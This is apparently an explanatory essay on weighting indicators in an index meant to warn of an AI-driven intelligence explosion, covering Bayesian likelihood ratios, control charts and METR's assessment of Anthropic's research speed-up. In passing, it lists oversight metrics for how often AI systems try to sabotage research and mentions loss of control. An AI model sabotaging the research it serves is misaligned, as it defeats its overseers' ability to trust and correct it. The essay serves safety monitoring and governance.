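# Weighting indicators of AI acceleration when no intelligence explosion has happened

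## What do the weights in an AI acceleration index do?

An AI acceleration index is a single score that combines several measurements of how fast AI is improving and how much AI contributes to its own improvement. It is meant to warn of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI so fast that years of progress take months or less. Companies and research groups already publish many of the measurements. To combine them, the index's designers choose a weight for each one, which sets how much it counts toward the score. In fields with a long record of past events, such as banking crises, statisticians can fit the weights to that record. No intelligence explosion has happened, so there is no such record for an AI index.

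Research staff at AI companies think up ways to make better models, write the code to test their ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results. AI systems now do part of this work. If they speed it up, better models will arrive sooner and speed up the next round by more, which is the feedback loop people fear. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions of people to the mere thousands who work on frontier AI research, because AI systems can run as many parallel copies.

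Several things counteract this feedback: researchers find the easy improvements first, experiments compete for limited computing power (compute), and training a new model can take months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used a simple economic model to compare the feedback with the diminishing returns. It concluded that the feedback would probably be stronger, because AI software seemed to be improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. The inputs are rough. For language models, the paper used a middle value between efficiency doubling every eight months and every four. Theory of this kind makes a runaway loop plausible but doesn't settle whether or when one will start, so finding out requires watching for it.

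A government has practical reasons to want a warning, since the responses that GovAI lists take time to prepare and would be expensive to invoke by mistake. They include a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, the option to shut down high-stakes experiments, and emergency plans for cyberattacks or loss of control. Public test scores alone are a poor basis for such decisions. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that these scores show a good deal about what models can do but not how much AI is speeding up AI development. AI companies hold the evidence that could show this, and they have their own interests in how it looks.

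### The indicators

An acceleration indicator is any measurement that should change when AI starts to speed up AI research. The candidates are numerous. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed fourteen metrics in four groups:

- experiments on AI systems, such as tests of research skill and of the compute needed to reach a fixed score;
- surveys of staff about productivity and about AI's part in major decisions;
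- operational records, such as how researchers spend their time;
- organisational facts, such as headcount, the use of compute, and which actions AI systems may take without approval.

Four of the fourteen concern only human oversight of the research, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage it. The other ten concern the extent of automation or the pace of progress, so they suit an acceleration index. Most of these ten fit, or nearly fit, one of five kinds.

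| Indicator | What it measures | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability trend | How fast the best models' test scores rise | A new training method; quirks of the tests |
| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text after its first stage of training | A larger training run |
| AI-led share of research work | The portion of research tasks that AI carries out while people supervise | A change in how graders classify tasks |
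| Labour uplift | The factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers | Enthusiasm or fatigue among the staff who report it |
| Compute allocation | How a company divides its computing power between training, experiments, internal use and customers | Swings in customer demand |

Capability trends are the easiest to follow from outside. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has an internal version, AECI. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. Growth in the time horizon sped up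 by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI observes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. So a capability trend can become nearly twice as steep when developers have simply found a productive new method.

Pretraining loss has the opposite limitation, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. It measures a model's error in predicting text during pretraining, so lower is better. If reinforcement learning did drive the 2024 acceleration, a loss curve would have shown little of it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's loss trend and proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would cross each limit only after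 their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve and some reservations.

The AI-led share measures the loop more directly. It is one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated them on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). By August, AI led about 26% of the work,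 up from under 1% in February, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. However, one Claude model is grading work done by others, and a new grader could change the figure even if the work stayed the same.

Labour uplift can differ a lot from the speed-up in AI progress, although the two are easily confused. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the labour uplift at a company whose AI progress has doubled in pace. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if only software speeds up, it must advance more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Software progress in turn needs both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas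 sooner, which raises Cotra's very uncertain estimate to about 10 times. METR (2026), in a July note on researcher uplift at Anthropic, guessed that overall research progress would double at a researcher uplift of only about 3.5. A reported uplift of 4 would therefore mean about a doubling under METR's guess, but well short of one under Cotra's estimate. Staff may also work faster without producing more of value, so METR (2026) designed a survey with separate questions about "speed" and "value".

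The telling change in compute allocation would be an increase in internal inference, which means running models for the company's own research, relative to the compute that serves customers. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking compute costs as a percentage of all research spending. That percentage should rise as machines take over work from salaried people, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive.

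Chan and colleagues want people to read such metrics together, since one metric's strengths can offset another's weaknesses. They also identify two problems that apply to any index built from them. Many of the metrics lag, recording automation that has already happened. The relationship between automation and progress may also be highly nonlinear. AI could do nearly all research tasks while one human task, such as setting the research direction, still limits the pace of progress. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

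Analysts usually rely on expert judgement to combine metrics. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR drew on model performance, training compute, staffing data, surveys and about 15 interviews. Its main estimate was that the pace of AI R&D had roughly doubled, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. An index replaces this judgement with a fixed rule that consists mostly of the weights.

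### Fitting weights to a record

Suppose that some other field has a good record of 20 events of the kind people want to predict and 200 quiet years in which no event was on the way (the numbers are invented). Two indicators, A and B, existed throughout, and each counts as firing when it is above its threshold.

| | Fired before an event (of 20) | Fired in a quiet year (of 200) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Log weight |
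|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator A | 14 | 30 | 70% | 15% | 4.7 | 1.54 |
| Indicator B | 10 | 10 | 50% | 5% | 10 | 2.30 |

The hit rate is the probability that an indicator fires when the event is coming. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it fires in a period when the event is not coming. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and the odds of the event should be multiplied by this ratio when the indicator fires. The weight in the last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio.

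B gets a larger weight than A, even though A catches more events, because B gives fewer false alarms in quiet years. A fired 44 times, and 30 of those alarms were false. B fired 20 times, and 10 were false. Before looking at either indicator, the odds of an event are 20 to 200, or 1 to 10. An alarm from A multiplies those odds by 4.7, which gives a probability of about 32%. An alarm from B multiplies them by 10, which gives a probability of 50%. B misses half the events, which matters a great deal to anyone relying on B alone, but the weight for an alarm measures only how much that alarm should change the odds.

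The absence of a signal is also evidence. When A gives no signal, the odds fall to about a third of their previous value (30% divided by 85%). When B gives no signal, they fall only to about half, because B often gives none before real events. A full index would subtract something for each indicator that gives no signal, and more for A than for B.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so an index can be a plain sum. If A and B both fire, the score is 1.54 plus 2.30, or 3.84. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 47 and raises the probability of the event from 9% to 82%.

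The index then needs a threshold of its own. A rule that raises an alarm when a score passes its threshold is called a trigger. For simplicity, this example leaves silences out of the sum. With a threshold of 1, either indicator can set off the alarm, so the index would catch about 17 of the 20 events but raise false alarms in 38 or 39 of the quiet years. With a threshold of 3, both indicators have to fire, which reduces false alarms to one or two in 200 years, but the index then catches only 7 events. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse a missed event is than a false alarm, and the weights don't measure that.

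AI companies already have simpler triggers. Cotra summarises the one in Anthropic's safety policy as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. It can be hard to tell whether even a single threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

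All the sums above assume that the indicators err independently: among the quiet years, A's false alarms must be no more common when B is also firing, and among the events, A's hits must be no more common when B has also hit. Suppose instead that A fired in every year that B did. The two would then have fired together before 10 events and in 10 quiet years. The likelihood ratio for a double alarm would be 10, the same as for B alone, and the right probability would be 50%. The index would give 82% because it counts the same evidence twice.

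AI indicators look likely to overlap in this way. The ECI and the time horizon both start from models' scores on test tasks, so a quirk of testing could distort both. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, so labour uplift and research compute will tend to rise together. Statisticians usually deal with overlap by fitting all the weights jointly, so that each indicator is weighted only for the information it adds to the others. A joint fit needs more events than separate fits, because it relies on cases in which one indicator fired and another did not.

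Twenty events are few, even for the simple table. The 95% interval for B's likelihood ratio runs from about 5 to 21, and for A's from about 3 to 7. Because the ranges overlap, the record is evidence that B deserves the larger weight, but not proof. More events would narrow the ranges.

For AI, people can start filling in the quiet-year column with test scores and company data from recent years. The "Fired before an event" column has no entries, unless the recent speed-up at Anthropic counts as an event, which depends on how an event is defined.

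## What can a record without an explosion say about the weights?

With only quiet years to go on, the data can supply the bottom of the likelihood ratio, the false-alarm rate, but not the top, the hit rate. (The sums below treat all recent years as quiet.)

### The hit rate stays where the analyst put it

Bayesian statistics makes the gap easy to see. An analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about an unknown rate before any data come in. A common prior for a rate is the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose parameters act like counts of imaginary past cases, a in which the indicator fired and b in which it didn't. Its mean is a/(a + b). If the indicator then fires in r of n real cases, the analyst adds the real counts to the imaginary ones and gets Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

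Suppose an indicator existed through eight years without an explosion and never fired. The analyst gives both of its rates the flat prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

| | Prior | Real cases | Updated distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Beta(1, 1) | 8 quiet years, 0 alarms | Beta(1, 9) | 10% |
| Hit rate | Beta(1, 1) | 0 events | Beta(1, 1) | 50% |

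The estimated false-alarm rate falls from 50% to 10%. The estimated hit rate stays at 50%, with a 95% interval from 2.5% to 97.5%, because there are no explosions to estimate it from. Even eighty quiet years would not change it. A more optimistic analyst who started with a Beta(8, 2) prior for the hit rate would keep that distribution, with its mean of 80%.

Years without an explosion can change the estimated hit rate only if the analyst's prior links hit rates to false-alarm rates. An analyst might assume, though no event has tested it, that indicators that trigger easily tend to have both more hits and more false alarms.

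The next table fixes the false-alarm rate at 10%, varies the hit rate, and starts from a 10% probability that an explosion is coming.

| Hit rate | Likelihood ratio | Log weight | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.69 | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 5 | 1.61 | 36% | 6% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2.25 | 51% | 0.6% |

All three rows fit the record so far equally well. Depending on the row, an explosion after an alarm could be anywhere from unlikely to slightly more likely than not. The last column varies even more in relative terms. With a hit rate of 95%, the absence of an alarm nearly rules out an explosion, but with a hit rate of 20% it is almost worthless as evidence. A government that relaxes because no alarm has gone off is relying heavily on a hit rate that nobody has measured.

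The problem gets worse when indicators disagree. Suppose indicator A fires and indicator B doesn't, both have false-alarm rates of 10%, and their errors are independent. If A's hit rate is 95% and B's is 20%, the probability of an explosion rises from 10% to 48%. If the hit rates are swapped, the probability falls from 10% to about 1%. A record without an explosion gives no reason to prefer either result. It can show whether A and B tend to give false alarms together, which helps with the double-counting problem, but it can't show whether they would tend to detect an explosion together.

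Even the sign of a weight is uncertain. If the hit rate were below 10%, an alarm from this indicator should lower the odds of an explosion. An indicator built on public models could have a hit rate that low. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Builds AI* that a company that gains an advantage from automated research may keep its best model to itself for longer. Public test scores might then level off just as progress inside the company accelerated.

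### How loosely eight years fix the false-alarm rate

We at least have data on the false-alarm rate, but only eight years of it. An indicator with no false alarms so far may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described a simple approximation for such cases in 1983, called the "rule of three". If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n.

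The rule follows from a short calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, that happens when n times p is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30.

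In Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example, an old dye for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. Under the rule, the new dye's rate could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's, so these results don't show that the new dye is safer.

The approximation is too rough for eight years, so it is better to solve the equation exactly. No alarms in eight independent years allows a true rate of up to 31% a year. Counting quarters instead of years doesn't lower this limit, because no alarms in 32 independent quarters allows up to 9% a quarter, which is equivalent to 31% a year. Getting the limit below 10% a year would take 29 years without an alarm.

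One false alarm in eight years still leaves the annual false-alarm rate very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 53%. Even if the hit rate were known to be 50%, the log weight could be anywhere from slightly below 0, where the indicator is useless, to about 5, where a single alarm is nearly conclusive. Over so short a record, the false-alarm rate can contribute as much uncertainty as the hit rate. More quiet years would reduce the uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, but not about the hit rate.

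An analyst still has to choose a number from the range, and the cautious-sounding choice can be wrong. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders that had tested about 13,000 newborns, all correctly negative, when Smith's daughter became the first to test positive. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. If the false-alarm rate had been zero, she would certainly have had the disorder. With the upper limit from the rule of three, the probability was only about 2%. Winkler and colleagues argue for using the mean of the updated distribution, which incorporated expert opinion about the test and gave a probability of about 5%.

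Taking the upper limit therefore made a positive test easier to dismiss. The same would happen with an AI trigger that had not gone off in eight years. If its hit rate were 50%, an alarm would raise a 10% probability to only 15% using the upper limit of 31% as the false-alarm rate, but to 36% using the mean of 10%. With so few data, the mean also depends on the prior. Another standard "neutral" prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives a mean false-alarm rate of 5.6%, and an alarm would then raise the probability to 50%.

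The screening calculation also needed a hit rate, which the 13,000 negative tests could not provide. Winkler and colleagues used an estimate of 99.9%. A laboratory can check such an estimate by testing blood from people known to have the disorder, but AI researchers have no equivalent sample of known intelligence explosions.

### Alarms that need only quiet data

There are methods that do without past events altogether. In novelty detection, an analyst describes how measurements normally behave and sets an alarm for readings that would be rare under that description. If normal readings exceed a threshold one time in 100, the threshold has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and setting it required no explosion. (With 32 quarterly readings, the analyst must assume a shape for the distribution to say anything about a 1-in-100 event.)

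With several indicators, the method produces weights of a sort. A two-point jump counts for more in a measurement that usually moves by half a point than in one that usually moves by five. Indicators that usually rise together count for less than they would if they moved independently. But these weights only measure how surprising a reading would be in normal times, and a chip shortage that halved the pace of AI progress would also produce very surprising readings.

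Control charts, which factories use to notice when a production process has drifted, apply this idea to a series of readings. The simplest kind judges each reading alone and raises an alarm when one falls far outside the normal range, commonly three standard deviations from the average. (A standard deviation is the typical size of the random variation.) This works for large jumps but can miss a small change that persists. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence over time instead. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, sets out the method for detecting an increase:

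1. Convert each reading into standard deviations above or below the normal average.
2. Subtract a reference value, k, equal to half the shift that the chart is meant to detect.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, h.

In normal times the subtraction pulls the total down toward zero, so only a run of high readings can push it up to the limit. In one of Bourazas's examples, k is 0.25, h is 5.597, and the process shifts slightly upward at reading 11:

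| Reading | Standard deviations from normal | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| 11 | 2.09 | 3.40 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 4.14 |
| 13 | 2.90 | 6.79 (alarm) |

The total had begun to climb by chance before the shift, and several high readings afterward took it over the limit. This was lucky, since by the standard formula a shift of that size takes about 22 readings to detect on average.

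The limit h sets the average time between false alarms. Suppose a government agency measures the growth in a capability index each quarter, and sets k at 0.5 to look for a shift of one standard deviation. With h at about 3.5, the chart gives a false alarm on average once every 200 quarters, or 50 years. With h at about 2.2, it gives one every 50 quarters on average. The method is attractive mainly because the agency can choose between these limits without knowing anything about explosions.

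How soon the chart would catch a real change depends on how big the change is. The formula gives these average delays for the stricter limit:

| Actual shift, in standard deviations | Readings until the alarm | Time at one reading a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56 | 14 years |
| 0.5 | 22 | 5½ years |
| 1 | 7 | Nearly 2 years |
| 2 | 3 | About 9 months |

An explosion could compress years of progress into months, so most of these delays are far too long. The looser limit would detect a one-standard-deviation shift in about five quarters instead of seven. Monthly readings would help only if each month brought new information, and major models aren't released every month.

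Among all charts with the same average time between false alarms, a CUSUM chart with k set to half the shift is mathematically guaranteed to have the shortest average delay. But this guarantee holds only for the shift the designer chose in advance. In its general form, the chart adds up the logarithms of likelihood ratios, the same quantity as the weights in an index. To calculate them, the designer has to specify how readings will behave after the change. A factory engineer may know how a worn tool affects the product, but an intelligence explosion's effect on an AI index is unknown. If we knew it, we would also know the hit rate, the chance of catching an explosion within a year.

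False alarms may also be more frequent than the usual tables indicate, because the tables assume that readings are independent. Bourazas shows that if half of each reading's deviation carries over to the next, the average time between false alarms falls from 200 readings to 38, or from 50 years to under 10 in the quarterly example. New AI models build on earlier ones, so some carry-over seems likely. Statisticians can estimate the carry-over, remove it and chart the rest, but they would have to estimate it from the same few dozen readings. A chart for the average can also raise an alarm when something else changes. In another of Bourazas's examples, the spread of the readings doubles while their average stays the same, and the alarm comes after about 15 readings.

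### Why more data may not settle the dispute

The missing hit rate could come from a theory of how AI research works, but researchers don't agree on one. If they did, they could estimate its parameters from ordinary years and calculate what an explosion would look like. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on automating AI research with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues report that the participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. The report's key finding is that new data may not be enough to decide between these views in advance.

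The two views rest on several models of AI research. In the "explosion" model, AI takes over more and more of the work, and the resulting productivity boost grows from perhaps 20% to a thousandfold. In the "fizzle" model, automation spreads the same way, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next. In the "Amdahl's law" model, named after a principle of computer science, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. In the "expanding pie" model, people keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI can't yet do.

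A rise in AI's share of research work at Anthropic from 26% to 60% would be consistent with every one of these models. Toner and colleagues describe how each group can fit results that seem to favour the other into its own view. People who expect rapid progress point to the growing share of automated tasks. Doubters answer that these tasks are unusually easy to specify and check, so automating them quickly only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. When doubters pointed to AI's trouble with operating a mouse and keyboard, people who expect rapid progress could blame poor software tools and predict that AI would catch up quickly once the tools improved.

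Barely changing one's mind in response to this record can be reasonable. Evidence should shift someone between two theories only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. If the rise in AI's share had a 90% chance under the explosion model and an 80% chance under the Amdahl model, a person who was evenly divided between them should move to only 53% confidence in the explosion model. An obstacle will barely affect the data until AI research reaches it, so its absence from the data so far is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

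A direct attempt to find disagreements about the near future had the same result. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint essay by people on both sides. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence, and *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread gradually, like electricity. Some of the essay's contributors spent two days at the CSET workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Both sides expected AI to reach expert scores on most existing benchmarks soon. Neither side would have been much surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

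The dispute also weakens the only number that years without an explosion seemed to provide for an index, its false-alarm rate. That rate comes from years when people did most of the research, and it may not apply once AI does. For example, a trigger set to fire when AI leads 80% of research work would never have fired so far, so its false-alarm rate would look low. If the Amdahl model is right, AI's share could pass 80% and stay there for decades without an explosion, and the trigger would give a false alarm every year.

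In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that one dataset can support opposite conclusions about how easily research labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a growing AI workforce can make up for a fixed supply of compute, and a software-driven explosion is possible as long as new ideas don't become too hard to find. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute will almost certainly stop the feedback loop.

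Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their basic model, research uses raw compute, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58. In an alternative model, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, and the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates differ because the two models price compute differently. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted spending toward it, as they would if it could replace staff. But the largest models grew so fast that each experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies shifted spending toward experiments anyway, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

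A weakness of the alternative estimate is that Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Better data could correct this, and GovAI is more hopeful than CSET about what company records could show. GovAI wants companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Whether experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models is an empirical question, and answering it would help to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two models and so narrow the dispute about compute.

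Evidence on other parts of the dispute may come late. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks on a ladder that runs from engineering through conducting experiments and proposing ideas to setting the overall direction. They warn that evidence about the top of the ladder may be scarce until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest timing how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs. Those timings would help forecast when AI will reach the top rung if it is only a harder version of those below it, but the people who expect slow progress doubt that it is.

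## What counts as an intelligence explosion, and has a partial one occurred?

The designers of an AI index have to decide what counts as an intelligence explosion, even though none has happened. Until they do, nobody can say whether an indicator has had a hit, a miss or a false alarm. Researchers who fit weights to past banking crises face the same kind of decision when they choose which bank failures count as crises.

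### What the event might be

GovAI defines an intelligence explosion by its speed. Forethought focuses on the mechanism, a feedback loop in software alone that continues even if the supply of chips stays the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a lower bar. In the version that took effect on July 8, Anthropic plans stronger precautions once it sees a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research.

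| Definition | What has to happen | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Automated AI research compresses years of AI progress into months or less | How many years, and how many months |
| Forethought | Better AI software speeds up software research by enough to outrun diminishing returns, without extra compute | How fast progress has to become before it counts |
| Anthropic's threshold | Progress runs at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, and AI is a plausible cause | How much of the doubling AI has to explain |

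The gaps matter when someone tries to score a real period. GovAI's wording would cover both two years of progress in eleven months, a speed-up of 2.2 times, and five years of progress in one month, a speed-up of 60 times. A government might want a warning of either, but the two events are very different, and an indicator that detects one may be poor at detecting the other.

Anthropic's threshold is more precise. The rate of progress must double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the old rate. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, and together they are worth a ninefold increase in compute. Twice that rate would be an 81-fold increase, because growth compounds. The old rate is the fastest that Anthropic observed over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. The company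 must also find it plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff, compute or general productivity, and that the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic counts expected doublings as well as observed ones.

Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for at most five times what they cost.

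Companies can rewrite thresholds like this. An earlier version of the policy compared progress in the world's most capable model with the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anyone who had fitted weights to that threshold would have had to refit them when the definition changed. The threshold is also a warning sign, so an index fitted to it would predict doublings, which may or may not lead to an explosion.

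### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that any of this has begun is the assessment METR published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and talked to researchers who could explain the internal numbers. METR could date a model that Anthropic never released by the day it became available to most employees, and so place it on the same timeline as the public models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

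Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Estimate | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
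| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brought nearly two years' worth of progress. METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case including their models could distort the comparison.

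The result depends considerably on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raises an earlier estimate of about 1.7, from Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model, to about 1.9. He thinks one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. With an index based on public releases, it would have been hard to distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration.

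METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025. METR reviewed Anthropic's data on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because they can see only a small part of the case for METR's conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, notes that they also include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other AI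 developers, which is a sensible worry.

There are some grounds for trusting METR's judgement. It kept control of its methods and conclusions and took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes METR as funded by donations. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It disclosed that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

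### What Anthropic had disclosed

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

The private report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought the public would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

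METR has a point, because a shortfall of 0.03 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements. If 1.9 is the midpoint of METR's uncertainty about AECI, an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The data are too noisy to show which side of such a threshold the company is on, and reporting only the side hides how close it is.

METR's separate review of the August report found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR had been harsher about the company's previous risk report, published in February. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also objected that the report's argument missed the possibility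 of AI speeding up research substantially before fully automating it, which METR now thinks has happened.

In early November, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, thinks METR's results show that the company has already crossed it. Companies have legal reasons to disclose risks early in such filings, so the phrase is weak evidence about the pace of research. It does show that by November the company was no longer confident of staying below the threshold for long.

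### How much of it was AI?

Critics of METR's attribution mostly accept that Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025. They disagree with METR about why.

OpenAI's models had gone through much the same change a year earlier. In November 2026 nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, that the doubling of the ECI trend in 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, at about the time reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar then. Their trend became about twice as steep in late 2025 and, like OpenAI's after its doubling, has been roughly straight since. If each company has had one doubling, Anthropic may have scaled up the same kind of reinforcement learning later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

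This explanation fits the start of the acceleration well, and METR itself suspects non-AI causes there. METR's 80% refers to what keeps progress fast now, but a new training method can also do that. Epoch AI found that reasoning models show both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. So Anthropic's year of faster progress is not much evidence that AI has become the cause. METR may have better evidence for this, but Anthropic has redacted it.

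Part of the rise may also come from a larger kind of model. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend for Anthropic's earlier leading models, equal to about five months of progress at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, a later release from a smaller class of model, scored only about 1 point above that trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. METR's analysis counts against a jump with no change of slope, but the public data do not clearly separate dprkay's version from a doubling of the slope without a jump. Two of the unreleased models on the graph also share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be versions of the same underlying models, which would leave fewer independent data points.

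A jump in model size doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's conclusion about training compute, because a company's compute can rise in steps while its long-run growth rate stays the same.

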